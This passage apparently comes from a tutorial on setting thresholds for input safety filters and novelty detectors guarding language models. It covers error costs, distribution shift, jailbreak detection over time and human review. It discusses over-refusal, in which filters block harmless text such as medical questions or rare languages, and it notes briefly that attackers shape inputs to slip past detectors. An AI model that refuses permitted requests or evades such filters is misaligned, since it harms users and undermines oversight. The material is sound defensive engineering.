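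This problem is hard to see on benchmarks because so many of their examples are harmful. In OR-Bench, 600 of the 2,100 test prompts are harmful, so if a filter flagged 95% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones, 88% of its alarms would be correct.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A low share of real alarms doesn't make a filter useless. That depends on what each kind of error costs. Let a false alarm cost 1 unit, such as a minute of a reviewer's time, and let a miss cost M units. The expected cost per input is

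(1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × miss rate × M.

The best threshold minimises this sum. The table compares three made-up settings of one filter over a million inputs, 100 of them unsafe.

| Setting | False alarms | Misses | Cost if M = 100 | Cost if M = 1,000 | Cost if M = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 5% of safe inputs | 49,995 | 5 | 50,495 | 54,995 | 99,995 |
| Flags 1% | 9,999 | 20 | 11,999 | 29,999 | 209,999 |
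| Flags 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 | 6,000 | 51,000 | 501,000 |

Each setting has the lowest total loss for one value of M. With M = 1,000, even the 5% setting is better than no filter, which would have a loss of 100,000. The 1% setting is better still, because going from 1% to 5% adds about 40,000 false alarms and catches only 15 more unsafe inputs. That is worthwhile only if a miss is worse than about 2,700 false alarms.

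By the same reasoning, a single input with probability p of being unsafe is worth flagging when pM > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + M). With M = 1,000, the filter should flag anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. A one-class score does not provide this probability. Estimating it requires some unsafe examples and a guess at how common they are.

False alarms can also do much more harm than wasting reviewers' time. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) identifies a frequent failure in which filters reject harmless text because it superficially resembles harmful text. Wrongly blocking the answer to an urgent medical question could endanger the user.

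### When normal use changes

The threshold remains right only while the distribution of safe scores stays the same. Suppose safe scores have a mean of 0, unsafe scores have a mean of −3.29, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Flagging everything below −1.645 catches 95% of unsafe inputs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If new users lower the mean safe score to −1, the same threshold wrongly flags 26% of safe inputs. Lowering the threshold to −2.645 brings this back to 5% but catches only 74% of unsafe inputs, so a new threshold cannot fully replace retraining.

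Chen and colleagues saw a more severe version of this when they added two new kinds of harmless text to the test. FreqMask-KM's AUC then ranged from 26.5% to 75.0% across six language models. On three of them it was below 50%, so the detector ranked safe inputs as more suspicious than unsafe ones more often than not.

Rescaling the scores separately in each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, corrected this and raised the AUC to at least 96.2%. The correction needs few labels, but it uses unsafe examples, so the result is no longer a pure one-class detector. The labelled sample also came from the same two new kinds of text as the test, so the next change in use might require new labels.

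Attacks also change over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) follows harmless prompts and jailbreaks over ten months. Its detector learned from human labels for the first month, then kept retraining on its own labels, and matched a model trained with correct labels for the whole period. People still need to check such a detector occasionally, because any harmful prompt it wrongly accepts can become a "safe" example when it next retrains.

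When unsafe inputs are rare, the total alarm rate is almost equal to the false alarm rate, so an operator can notice a jump from 5% to 26% without any labels. An increase in misses is much harder to notice from the alarm rate. People can also design harmful inputs to look normal and get past these detectors.

### What an alarm should trigger

An alarm from a novelty detector means that the input is unfamiliar to the system, which is a reason to trust its output less. Abstaining makes sense when the main risk is a poor answer. Hofmann and colleagues mention a model trained to summarise BBC articles that often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". Telling the user that no summary is available would be better. But refusing every unfamiliar input as a general safety policy would shut out people who write in rare languages.

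A second check can reduce false alarms before anyone is refused. If it also catches 95% of unsafe inputs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and its errors are independent of the first filter's, the 50,090 alarms fall to about 2,590, of which 90 are real. Human review at one minute per alarm would take 43 hours instead of 835.

In practice, the errors will not be fully independent. A second novelty detector would probably flag the same Swahili recipe, so the second check should examine whether the request is harmful. For borderline cases, Ganguly and colleagues suggest a slower method that reasons about context and intent. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* reports test times of 0.04 seconds for a small classifier and about one second for the language model GPT-4o. Using the slower model only on the flagged 5% would add about 0.05 seconds per input on average.

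The second check cannot catch a harmful request that the first filter accepted, so a guard model has to examine familiar inputs too, including the plain English request for a threatening letter.

Human review is most valuable for the few cases that remain, especially if a mistake would be hard to undo. For example, an AI agent about to delete files in an unfamiliar situation could wait for a person's approval. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) advises against fully replacing human oversight with its filter when stakes are high. Reviewers can also add harmless cases to the training data, as Feng and colleagues did with the Swahili conversations, but they should check that the filter still catches harmful requests of the same kind.
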